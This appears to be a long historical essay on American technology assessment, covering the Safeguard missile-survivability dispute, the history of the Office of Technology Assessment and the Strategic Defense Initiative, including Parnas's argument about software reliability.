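
The most bitter argument in the hearings was over what share of American missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1975. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported Safeguard, calculated about 5%, while George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst at MIT, estimated 25%. Both considered a Soviet force of up to 500 SS-9 missiles. In May 1969 the Soviet Union had a little over 200, according to *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (The Press, 1969).

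Wohlstetter assumed that if some Soviet missiles failed, commanders could quickly re-aim others at the targets those missiles had missed, but Rathjens knew of no evidence that they had a technique for doing this. The outcome of an attack also depended on the number, size and accuracy of the warheads, and on how much blast a silo could withstand.

A hypothetical example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose 500 missiles with three warheads each attack 1,000 silos. One missile in five fails, and a warhead that arrives has a 95% chance of destroying its silo. Without re-aiming, each warhead has a 76% chance of destroying its silo (0.8 × 0.95). Half the silos face one warhead and half face two, so about 150 silos survive, or 15%. With perfect re-aiming, the 1,200 working warheads cover every silo at least once, and only about 40 survive, or 4%. Without re-aiming, but with tougher silos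 that an arriving warhead has an 80% chance of destroying, about 245 survive.

The size of the Soviet force matters even more. With 300 missiles instead of 500, about 32% of the silos survive even with perfect re-aiming. Doty argues that 500 was close to the best possible number for Safeguard's supporters, because with many fewer SS-9s Minuteman would not have needed the defence, and with many more the attack would have overwhelmed it. Time's *The ABM* quotes Jerome Wiesner, a leading critic, as admitting that analysts pick plausible numbers and "use them to make whatever point serves our purpose."

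### The Society's inquiry

Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for people who analyse decisions mathematically, to investigate how his opponents had behaved. In its 1971 report, the society's committee praised Wohlstetter's calculation and severely criticised Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. A column by Joseph Alsop, reprinted in *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, quotes the committee's finding that Rathjens had committed "specific abuses of professional standards". The committee also faulted Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg for presenting some calculations as official.

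Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner replied with a 26-page statement. According to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971), they called the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" that they knew of. Five of the twelve members of the Society's council had also objected to it.

One critic, Douglas Brooks, a member of the profession, complained that the committee had studied the wrong question. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters in the Society's journal, he objected that it had spent 63 pages mainly on whether Minuteman was vulnerable, and less than two on the administration's failure to address how easily an enemy could counter the defence. Leslie Edie, the Society's vice president, answered that the committee had to limit its work somehow.

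The procedure was also questionable. Garwin compared it to a court with no rules, no limits on its jurisdiction and no safeguards for the accused. Wohlstetter was a member of the Society, but none of the six people it criticised were. At least one of them, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, heard nothing about the inquiry until he received the report. Edie thought it proper for a profession to judge outsiders who used its methods, as statisticians might judge the work of the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey.

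The committee also seems to have applied different standards of proof. It accepted Wohlstetter's assumption about re-aiming because the technique was possible, without evidence that anyone had it. Panofsky had doubted that Soviet submarines could keep Minuteman missiles in their silos by exploding warheads overhead. The committee said anyone who doubted this had to consider "all reasonable tactics" and show that none would work.

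Doty, who was unsympathetic to the inquiry, accepts that Rathjens made some small errors. The committee was therefore probably right about some of the arithmetic, but correcting it would not have settled whether the Senate should buy Safeguard. The gap between 5% and 25% was about 200 missiles, whereas one Army analysis, which Kissinger passed to Nixon in early 1970, found that the first two Safeguard sites would save 20 missiles in an all-out attack.

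### From twelve sites to one

Nixon's papers show that the people building Safeguard shared many of the critics' doubts. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned the White House that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little militarily. The Army's missile defence agency wanted a different design for protecting silos. In January 1971 Kissinger wrote that the administration was "justifying a missile defense which won't work".

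Senators did not see these papers, but they were becoming more sceptical. In 1970 Nixon asked for money to extend Safeguard, although Laird had promised to test the first sites before building more. Technical witnesses pointed out that nobody had answered their criticisms from the year before, and that China had still not tested a missile able to reach the United States. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which usually supported weapons programmes, approved two more Minuteman sites but refused four meant mainly for defence against China. Even the two extra sites barely passed the full Senate, after a White House aide showed wavering members a telegram in which the chief American arms negotiator called the sites essential to the talks.

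The talks with the Soviet Union had begun in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each country to one site around its capital. The Soviet Union quickly agreed, since it already had one around Moscow, but the Senate would not pay for one around Washington. Nixon then proposed that the Soviet Union keep its site while the United States kept four. The Soviet side called this "manifestly inequitable". The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one.

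| Stage | Main purpose | American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, 1967 | Defend the population against China | 15 areas, ten of them major cities |
| Safeguard plan, 1969 | Defend Minuteman, then the population | Up to 12, away from cities |
| Approved by Congress, 1971 | Defend Minuteman | 4 |
| Treaty limit, 1972 | Defend the capital and one missile field | 2 |
| In service, 1975 | Defend Minuteman in North Dakota | 1 |

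The North Dakota site became fully operational around the end of September 1975. On 2 October the House voted to deactivate it. The Senate agreed in November but allowed one radar to keep running, and the Army withdrew the system in February 1976. The system had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

### What reduced and then closed the system

Local opposition best explains why Sentinel stopped and why the missiles left the cities. A Defense Department study found that newspapers that had supported Sentinel turned against it when the Chicago protests began. But most residents only wanted the missiles elsewhere, so their opposition cannot explain why Congress later refused sites far from any suburb. Primack and von Hippel argue that the protests mattered later because they made missile defence a national issue on which Congress felt able to decide for itself.

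Technical assessment probably did most to reduce the plan from twelve sites to four. Doty credits it with persuading Senator John Stennis, who led the move to cut the population defence in 1970. The critics had failed to stop the first two sites in 1969, but a year later they could point to a broken promise as well as objections that were still unanswered.

The bargaining-chip argument helped to save Safeguard in 1969 and 1970, but the treaty then ended any prospect of expanding it. Congressional resistance also contributed to the treaty. Laird testified that he accepted the limits because he had concluded that Congress would never authorise the full system. He had an interest in blaming Congress for a concession, and he had never much wanted the population defence himself, but the Senate's refusals did come before the treaty.

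The treaty did not require the United States to close its last site, in North Dakota, and the Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow under the same limits. But American officials had already told Congress that a Soviet attack could overwhelm the site, and once the treaty ruled out any more sites, even committed supporters found the running costs hard to justify.

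## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress had very few technical experts of its own during the fights over the supersonic airliner and missile defence. In October 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study technologies for its committees. The Office opened in early 1974, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In that time it published about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, but it is hard to find a programme that any of them ended.

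### Why Congress wanted its own experts

Complaints about relying on the executive's experts predated both disputes. In August 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska proposed a congressional science office, arguing that committees too often took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if a programme went ahead. His bill never reached a vote. In a 1995 article included in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, the historian Gregory Kunkle finds the same worry in both parties during the 1960s.

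In 1963 the House science committee set up a subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, to work out what advice Congress needed. Daddario was enthusiastic about new technology but wanted a way to foresee its side effects, particularly on the environment. His subcommittee's report of October 1966 was the first to use the term "technology assessment", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009). Harvey Brooks then chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on the idea. Its 1969 report, *Technology: Processes of Assessment and Choice*, recommended that assessors neither promote nor regulate technology.

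Daddario introduced a bill in April 1970, alarming some people in industry, who called the idea "technology arrestment". William Baker, who ran research at Bell Laboratories, told Business Week in 1972 that the only sure result would be to "restrain technical progress." Joseph Coates of the National Science Foundation thought these fears were unfounded. He called stopping a project that already had commitment "the least likely consequence", and expected assessment to steer such projects towards less harmful forms.

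Daddario answered that he wanted information, not regulation. He also thought an assessment office could have prevented much of the confusion over the airliner. Warnings about skin cancer had come from the aircraft's opponents, and promises about the balance of payments from its sponsors, so members of Congress discounted both. Supporters increasingly presented the Office as a way to strengthen Congress against the executive. Kunkle thinks the bill would have failed without that argument.

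### A board of politicians

The first draft gave members of the public seven of the 13 seats on the Office's governing board, and the 1971 bill gave them four of 11. The final law gave them none, according to a Congressional Research Service history of the proposals. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, had objected that the president would appoint the four public members. He counted seven of the 11 votes as the president's, including those of the director and the heads of two existing agencies. The House accepted his amendment and passed the bill by 256 votes to 118.

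Under *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, six senators and six representatives sat on the office's board, three from each party in each chamber. The director also sat on it but had no vote. The board appointed the director for six years and could dismiss him sooner. A separate advisory council included ten members of the public.

The Act required federal agencies to supply information when the Office asked for it, and allowed the board to subpoena witnesses and documents. The Office could publish its work unless the material was secret or the board withheld it on grounds that already applied to other government records. It was therefore independent of the agencies whose programmes it studied, but it depended on Congress for its money, its director and its choice of subjects.

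The advisory council lost its influence almost at once. When its members began suggesting topics at a meeting in January 1974, Representative Charles Mosher, the board's vice-chairman, warned them that Congress would "immediately rebel" if the Office seemed to be making policy. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, then wanted a study of generic drugs for his health subcommittee, which had heard contradictory evidence from manufacturers and officials. The board approved the study without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975.

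Daddario, who had left the House, became the Office's first director and deferred to the board. His successor, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities and lasted about a year. John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979, asked committees each year what they needed. Under him, the Office mostly answered questions that committees had already decided to ask, rather than watching for trouble and warning Congress about it, as Daddario had imagined.

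### From request to report

A study usually began with conversations between the Office and a committee's staff. The committee's chairman then made a formal request, in most cases together with its senior member from the other party. The Office's staff checked whether they had enough people and money, and whether interest in the study was broad and bipartisan. If so, they wrote a proposal for the board to approve.

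The Office then chose an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome, looking for members who disagreed with one another. The panel met two or three times to suggest other approaches and criticise drafts, but did not have to reach a consensus. Peter Blair, an assistant director, said in 1994 that Congress probably would not have asked for the study if a consensus had been possible. Not requiring one avoided the bland compromises that Harvey Brooks had complained about in other advisory committees.

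A small team did the research, with help from contractors, workshops and site visits. Outside reviewers, often as many as a hundred, read the draft. The director approved the final version, and the board voted on whether to release it. Members voted for release if they thought the Office had followed a fair process, even if they disagreed with the result. One member voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of the study's options.

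The whole process typically took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, not counting overheads.

The Office's reports set out options and their likely consequences, but seldom recommended one. The bill's supporters had promised this in 1972 to reassure members of Congress who feared the Office would become a rival policymaker. Garwin's panel had told Nixon to stop backing the airliner, but a report in the Office's style would have described the likely results of continuing, redesigning or cancelling it, and left the choice to Congress.

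This made the reports useful to both sides of a dispute, and the staff were proud when both sides cited them. It also makes the reports' influence hard to trace, because members on either side of a vote could have relied on the same report.

### What the reports changed

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on the Office's board, gave the fullest list of its achievements in a House tribute the day before the Office closed. He credited its work on farm policy with important changes at the Department of Agriculture, and its study of computers in schools with a shift towards supporting teachers. He said a report on climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. Most of his claims were about information and policy in general, and he did not credit the Office with halting any technology programme.

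Houghton supported the Office and sometimes overstated its achievements. He said its studies between 1985 and 1990 had made clear that the collapse of centrally planned economies was inevitable. He also mentioned a 1975 report on preventing oil spills from tankers, which the Office reissued in 1990 after the Exxon Valdez accident. The analysis was evidently still useful after 15 years, but the renewed demand for it does not suggest that the first edition had solved the problem.

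In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to finance plants that would turn coal and shale into substitutes for oil. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment's *Increased Automobile Fuel Efficiency and Synthetic Fuels* compared this approach with making cars more efficient. The office thought the country could still be importing 4 to 5 million barrels of oil a day in 2000 if efforts to replace imports only partly succeeded and market forces did little to help. It also doubted that American carmakers would keep investing in efficiency at the same pace unless their sales and profits improved.

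Congress abolished the corporation at the end of 1985. By then, falling oil prices had weakened the case for expensive substitutes, and companies had been dropping out of projects. In *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Progress in Aiding Synthetic Fuels Development* (1984), the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) had also examined the corporation's progress and the reasons for the withdrawals. Houghton credited the Office of Technology Assessment with a part in the debate over the 1980 law that set up the corporation, but not with the corporation's end.

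**The MX missile.** The Air Force wanted to protect 200 MX missiles, a large new nuclear type, by moving them among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. In September 1981 the Office reported that five ways of basing the missile, including the shelters, looked feasible but all had serious drawbacks. It doubted that any could provide many survivable missiles much before the end of the decade.

President Reagan dropped the shelters a few weeks later. He had criticised the plan during his election campaign, and the Mormon Church and many residents of the two states opposed it, which could explain his decision without the report. Congress eventually limited the force to 50 missiles. They went into Minuteman silos, although the Air Force had been looking for a new kind of base because it thought those silos were vulnerable. The programme changed, but it did not follow the Office's analysis of how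 to make the missiles survive.

**Social Security computers.** In 1982 the Social Security Administration told Congress that its services might be seriously disrupted unless it modernised its computers. Congress could not easily check this, a typical problem when a legislature is warned by a programme's sponsor. The Office reviewed the modernisation in *The Social Security Administration and Information Technology* (1986), and the agency's *Reports by OTA* lists a second major study in 1994, on its strategy of decentralising its computers. The agency was thus still pursuing large computer projects eight years after the first study, so any effect that study had was on what the agency bought or when.

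Claims that the Office saved money are weaker still. In 1972 H.R. Gross, a frugal Iowa Republican, mocked the idea that a new board would save "I do not know how many billions of dollars." In 1995 Representative Henry Hyde defended the Office by saying that Congress needed a source of information that "can save us millions and billions," but he was describing what good advice could save, not what the Office had saved. Houghton's tribute lists prizes, reprints and the 48,000 reports that the government's printers sold in 1980, but gives no figure for savings. To calculate one, he would have had to know what Congress would have spent without the advice.

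Several European countries set up assessment bodies on the American model, and Denmark offers a clearer case of influence. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which served the parliament, brought together a panel of ordinary citizens to question experts on genetic engineering and write recommendations. The panel opposed using public research money to engineer animals, and parliament left that work out of the first national biotechnology programme. The panel had made a specific recommendation, which the American Office seldom did. Because the programme was still being planned, parliament could follow the advice without withdrawing money from a project already funded.

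### The case against the Office

Critics most often complained that the Office was slow, and its own figures support them. A chairman who asked for a report at the start of a two-year Congress might receive it at the very end, after the relevant vote. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House science committee from 1995, later said that reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. The Office also gave briefings and wrote shorter papers during studies, and at its busiest its staff testified more than once a week. This helped committees already in touch with the staff more than everyone else.

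The charge that the Office duplicated other agencies' work dates from the 1972 debate, when Gross asked why the GAO could not do the job. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw the Office's budget, said colleagues kept telling him it repeated other agencies' studies. He had also heard that most of its reports gathered dust in a warehouse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* collects these criticisms alongside the replies. A House subcommittee that reviewed the Office in 1977 and 1978 concluded that no other congressional agency could duplicate it.

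The GAO reviewed the Office in 1977 and found that it had made "significant contributions in areas of concern to Congress", according to Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan*. The GAO had some reason to be less favourable, since it was one of the agencies that might have inherited the Office's work. But its head also sat on the Office's advisory council, and the review came before most of the Office's best-known reports. The finding is better evidence that the Office's early work was useful than that Congress needed a separate agency to do it.

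Conservatives also thought the Office was biased. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro called its studies "frequently shoddy" and said that many followed Kennedy's interests and opinions. After the Office criticised Reagan's missile defence programme, Senator Jesse Helms accused it of being obsessed with proving the president wrong. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* attributes much of the later Republican opposition to a belief that the Office made liberal ideas look scientific.

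The suspicion had some basis, because Democrats controlled at least one chamber of Congress throughout the Office's working life until 1995, and so chaired many of the committees that chose its subjects. There is less evidence that the Office was biased against new technology. Houghton, a Republican, thought that it usually erred on the side of optimism. A 1984 Heritage Foundation paper accused staff of trying to discredit missile defence, but judged the Office's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies.

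Richard Sclove, who wanted the public to have more say in technology policy, made almost the opposite complaint. He argued that the Office gave the misleading impression that policy analysis could be objective, when even deciding what a study should cover required value judgments.

### Why neutrality did not save it

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber attributes the Office's caution to the structure of Congress. A president's adviser serves one person and can gain influence by taking that person's side. The Office served dozens of committees in two chambers, and both parties had a say in its future. A report that took a side would have pleased some members and antagonised others, so the safest strategy was to be useful to all of them.

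In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, reported that members of both parties considered the Office highly credible. The project attributed this credibility largely to the Office's "efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues," as quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

The same essay quotes Bimber as saying that the Office was weak because its role in making policy was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of its sister agencies. Congress uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimates when it writes a budget and relies on the GAO to audit spending, but no bill had to wait for a report from the Office of Technology Assessment. The Office's neutrality had limited the number of members who wanted to close it, but had given few members a strong reason to keep it open.

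As the threat of closure grew, Kunkle wrote that if the Office claimed only to provide information, Republicans could ask why the Congressional Research Service should not do the job, but claiming a bolder role in shaping technology policy would confirm what they disliked about it. Walker wanted shorter studies that fitted the budget calendar, but Kunkle pointed out that long studies were the main thing still distinguishing the Office from its rivals.

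### The closure

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. Their leaders announced that they would eliminate the Office, which then had about 200 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. Closing it would save little, but Congress would be cutting its own budget before cutting other people's programmes. The House also never appointed its six members to the Office's board that year, so half the seats were empty and the Office had fewer defenders.

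Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, said that the Office had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. Houghton proposed moving it into the Congressional Research Service, with about 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million.

Accounts conflict on whether Houghton's amendment passed. The Congressional Research Service states that it did not, but also quotes a Senate committee report saying the House adopted it. The committee was probably right about the House vote. *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*, a 1995 news report by Sternberg, describes a House plan to save the Office that had bipartisan backing but that the Senate could still undo. The Senate committee opposed the transfer because it thought a merger would substantially harm the Research Service. The final law provided only enough money to close the Office, which shut on 29 September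 1995.

Like the supersonic airliner, the Office depended on a yearly vote for its money, and losing one was enough to close it.

### Successors and attempts at revival

Senator Daniel Inouye had warned in 1995 that the other agencies would probably face cuts too. Between 1985 and 2018, Congress cut the Research Service by 29% and the GAO by 41%, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018). Congress made more requests to the National Academies just after the closure, but soon went back to its old level.

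The GAO slowly became the nearest thing to a replacement for the Office. In 2001 Congress gave it up to $500,000 for a trial assessment and asked for results by the following June. The GAO chose to assess technologies that identify people at borders by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits. It consulted 35 outside experts at two meetings and published its report in November 2002, five months late but in less time than the Office had usually taken.

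By 2019 the GAO had produced 16 technology assessments. That year it set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) predicted that Congress would let the team grow if committees came to trust and rely on it. Gibbons had built up the Office in much the same way.

In *Securing America's Future* (2023), the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment recommended a rapid assessment body that would serve the executive as well as Congress. Its programme managers would have limited terms and recruit researchers from across the country for each problem. The proposal addresses the complaint that the OTA was slow, but much of the new body's work would be advising the government on where to invest in technology, which is a different task from judging whether a programme should stop.

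Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so to reopen the Office it would only have to vote the money and appoint a new board and advisory council. The House came closest in 2019, when it included $6 million for the Office in its spending bill for 2020, but the final law left the money out. Later campaigns have also failed, and the Office is still closed after more than thirty years.

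## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

The 1972 treaty on missile defence left the American and Soviet populations almost undefended against each other's missiles. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan said on television that he wanted an alternative to this arrangement. He asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its opponents called Star Wars. It cost about $30 billion over ten years and never put a defence against long-range missiles into service.

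The speech appears in *From the Archive* (Reagan, Cooper and Abrahamson, 2023), alongside a 1993 defence of the programme by two of its former directors, Henry Cooper and General James Abrahamson. Reagan admitted that the task might take until the end of the century or longer. He announced it before ordering detailed studies of whether it was possible. A panel under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, then advised that new technologies justified a major effort and proposed a five-year, $26 billion research plan.

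In April 1984 the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), under Abrahamson, to run the programme. At first it mostly took over research that the armed services and other agencies were already doing. Only $50 million of its first year's money went to new projects.

### Three layers and one shared fault

A long-range missile burns its engines for four or five minutes after launch. During this boost phase it is hot, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads. It then releases the warheads and any decoys, which coast through space before falling back into the atmosphere. SDIO wanted to attack at each stage. Some of its weapons would destroy a target by colliding with it, while others, called directed-energy weapons, would use lasers or particle beams.

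Suppose the Soviet Union launches 10,000 warheads at three layers of defence, and each layer stops 90% of the warheads that reach it. The first layer lets 1,000 through, the second 100 and the third 10. Those ten could still destroy ten cities, but the three layers together would have stopped 99.9% of the warheads, even though each layer misses one in ten. If each layer stops only 80%, 2,000 warheads get through the first layer, 400 the second and 80 the third.

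The calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose each layer has a one in 20 chance of containing a software error that makes it useless in a real attack. If the errors are unrelated, about 30 warheads get through on average. But if all three layers rely on the same program, perhaps for tracking targets, an error in it disables them all. Then 10 warheads get through in 19 cases out of 20, and all 10,000 get through in the other case. The average rises to about 510, nearly all of it from the one case in which every layer fails.

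### The assessments of 1984 to 1988

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote the first major outside assessment for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. He had worked at the Pentagon and had access to classified studies. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (April 1984), he concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon asked the Office to withdraw the paper. The Office had outside experts review it, then refused to withdraw it.

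One of Carter's concerns was that the Soviet Union could build missiles with a much shorter boost phase, giving the most valuable layer of the defence little time to work. Supporters of SDI thought this would be harder than it seemed. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Holmes (1988) drew on testimony by the weapons scientists Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan. He argued that a missile that released its warheads low in the atmosphere would lose its light decoys to air resistance. He also argued that the Soviet Union would have to spend billions of dollars redesigning its missiles, and that each would carry fewer warheads.

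The Office of Technology Assessment's next study, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), was much broader. Two congressional committees had asked for it, and its advisory panel included Carter, Richard Garwin and Robert McNamara as well as generals and executives from Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta. The report was intended to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate, but it did firmly conclude that the United States could not guarantee its population's survival if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it.

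They also noticed that the programme did not appear to aim at protecting the population against a determined Soviet attack. Officials instead said that research would lead to defences that cost less than the missiles needed to overcome them, and that the two countries would then negotiate and deploy defences while cutting their missiles. The safety of cities would depend at least as much on those cuts as on the weapons in space.

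The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, published its own study of directed-energy weapons in April 1987. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel Prize-winning laser physicist at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the group, which received classified briefings from SDIO. The group estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research before an informed decision about these weapons was possible. Many of the candidate devices had to improve at least 100-fold in power or in other ways. The group did not study weapons that work by collision, which SDIO expected to have ready sooner.

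In December 1985, Congress passed a law requiring the Office of Technology Assessment's last major study, *SDI* (1988). The Office gave Congress a classified version in August 1987, then spent months arguing with the Pentagon about what it could publish. SDIO helped to produce a public version, but the Pentagon still withheld the last three chapters, on how an enemy might attack or evade the defence. In the preface, the staff complained that this "stifles rational public debate" without keeping anything useful from the Soviet Union.

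The 1988 study examined the first phase of the system, which SDIO hoped to start deploying in the 1990s. This phase would have several hundred satellites carrying small interceptor rockets, and thousands of ground-based rockets to hit warheads in space. The Office thought that, on optimistic assumptions, the United States might deploy it between 1995 and 2000. Depending on how the Soviet Union responded, the system might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the warheads in a full attack. Nuclear-armed missiles fired straight up at the satellites would seriously threaten it. The Office also found that SDIO had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries had such weapons in orbit, when each might gain a great deal by shooting first.

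### Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, one of the founders of software engineering, had advised the Navy on flight software for its attack aircraft and did not object to military work. In 1985 he joined an SDIO panel on computing, which paid its members $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks and sent SDIO eight short essays explaining why. *American Scientist* published them that autumn as "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems".

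His argument starts with a difference between software and most other things engineers build. If a bridge holds 50 tons and 100 tons, it will almost certainly hold 75, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. A program's behaviour can change completely when one input changes slightly. Large programs also have too many possible states to test more than a tiny share of them. Programmers therefore make software reliable mostly by letting people use it, finding the errors and fixing them.

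Parnas thought missile defence ruled out this process. The program would have to recognise warheads and decoys whose characteristics the enemy controlled and could change. It would run on a network of computers, some of which might be destroyed during the battle. Nobody could test it under real conditions, because that would take thousands of missiles, nuclear explosions in space and an opponent trying to defeat it. It would probably be used only once, and the war would be over before programmers could fix anything.

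Parnas also considered whether new methods could help. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but such a proof is of little use when nobody can specify what a Soviet attack will look like. He did not expect artificial intelligence or automatic programming to solve the problem either.

He accepted that the system might happen to work, but objected that nobody could have good reason to trust it beforehand. The United States would therefore have to keep its nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union would probably build more because it could not count on the defence failing.

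Computing experts had given similar warnings about Safeguard in 1969, with little effect. The historian Rebecca Slayton explains why in *Arguments That Count* (2013). Physicists could back their objections with established laws and calculations that other physicists could check. Programmers had seen many projects fail but had no comparable body of agreed knowledge, so their warnings sounded more like opinion. By 1985 software engineering had textbooks, standard examples and recognised authorities such as Parnas. Six months after he resigned, Congress ordered the Office's study and specifically asked whether SDI's software was feasible.

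### What "catastrophic failure" meant

Parnas sat on the advisory panel for the 1988 study, as did Gerold Yonas, SDIO's former chief scientist, and SDIO sent an observer. The Office concluded that there was a "significant probability" that the system would suffer a catastrophic failure in its first wartime use. It defined catastrophic failure, somewhat arbitrarily, as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance. In the three-layer example, such a failure would mean stopping at most 999 of 10,000 warheads instead of 9,990.

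The Office's staff compared the proposed software with the long-distance telephone network, air traffic control, Safeguard, and the Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles. They found none close enough to serve as a model. The telephone network had become highly dependable, but only after years of use and repair. The staff suspected that the missile defence software might not even pass the more realistic tests engineers could devise in peacetime.

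Newspapers obtained the findings in April 1988, and some reported that the system would probably fail. John Gibbons, the Office's director, and Abrahamson then wrote a joint letter to the *Washington Post* saying that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood. Holmes took this to mean that failure was possible in theory but the chances were "remote". That reading is hard to reconcile with the report, which defines a significant probability as one "large enough to take seriously". The Office gave no number, but its wording would fit a risk of 20% much better than one in a million.

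### The reply on software

The panel that Parnas had left became known as the Eastport Study Group and reported in December 1985. Its members thought the software was feasible, but they agreed that SDIO's contractors had approached it badly by designing the weapons and sensors first and expecting the software to tie everything together. The group recommended designing the whole system around software that people could write and test.

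This meant dividing the defence into small battle groups that could fight mostly on their own and send summaries to the level above. The disadvantage was that two groups might fire at the same missile. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), the panel estimated early on that even a defence with no coordination at all would need only 20% more weapons to do as well as a perfectly coordinated one.

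By 1989 SDIO was considering Brilliant Pebbles, a design with thousands of small interceptor satellites, each with its own computer and sensors. Supporters thought this solved much of the software problem because the other satellites could keep working if one computer crashed, and each program would be shorter and easier to test. The Heritage Foundation cited an estimate of 700,000 lines of code for all of Brilliant Pebbles, compared with 16 million for Aegis. Some critics had estimated that SDI would need 100 million.

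These figures answered critics who had objected mainly to the software's size, but Parnas's argument did not depend on size. Separating the computers also does not make their errors independent. Thousands of identical satellites would carry copies of the same program, so an error that caused one to misidentify a decoy as a warhead could cause all of them to do the same.

The two sides also disagreed about testing. Heritage pointed out that a program cannot distinguish a realistic simulation from a real attack, so engineers could test it against thousands of simulated wars. This would certainly find many errors. But the people who write a simulation have to guess what the enemy will do, and the same wrong guess can end up in both the program and the test. In 1986 SDIO tracked and destroyed a target in orbit using a million lines of code that worked the first time. The result was impressive,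 but SDIO owned the target and knew what it would look like.

Supporters also accused the critics of a double standard, since the United States relied on nuclear forces it had never tested in a full-scale war. SDIO officials made the same point about Minuteman missiles and Aegis. The comparison works less well for a defence of cities than for some other kinds of defence. If half the Minuteman missiles failed to launch, the rest could still destroy the Soviet Union, but a city defence that missed half the warheads would be a disaster.

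The two sides therefore differed partly about what the defence was for. Parnas was judging a system that would let Americans stop relying on retaliation, as Reagan had hoped, and Americans would need very good reasons to trust such a system. Heritage wanted a system that would make Soviet planners less sure an attack would succeed. A defence could do that even if its chance of failing was unknown, because the planners would not know whether it would fail either.

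### Requests and votes

Congress cut SDI's budget request every year. The table gives approximate figures for the Defense Department's part of the programme. Congress usually voted the money in the months around the start of the fiscal year, so it voted the money for fiscal year 1989 in 1988.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Voted ($ billion) | Share voted | What had happened before the vote |
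|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 78% | Carter's paper |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 73% | Parnas's resignation; the Office's 1985 report |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67% | New legal limits on the federal deficit |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 69% | The Physical Society's study |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 82% | The Office's 1988 report |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 78% | Communist governments losing power in Eastern Europe |
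| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 64% | The end of the Warsaw Pact in sight; talks on cutting the deficit |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 79% | The Gulf War |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 70% | The end of the Soviet Union |

Even with these cuts, SDI grew quickly in its first years. Hale (1987), an official at the Congressional Budget Office, told a House committee that SDI's share of Pentagon research money had risen from 4% in 1984 to 9% in 1987, and would reach 23% by 1992 if Congress approved every request. Because the Pentagon planned almost no growth in its total research budget, other projects would have to shrink.

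The cuts mainly reduced the number of options the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization could pursue. Its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) said that some work had fallen one or two years behind and that some alternatives had been dropped altogether. For example, officials cut back research on electromagnetic guns to protect work on interceptors with ordinary rocket engines. They feared that more cuts would force them to choose between early deployment and the advanced technologies that later phases would need.

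### From a shield to limited strikes

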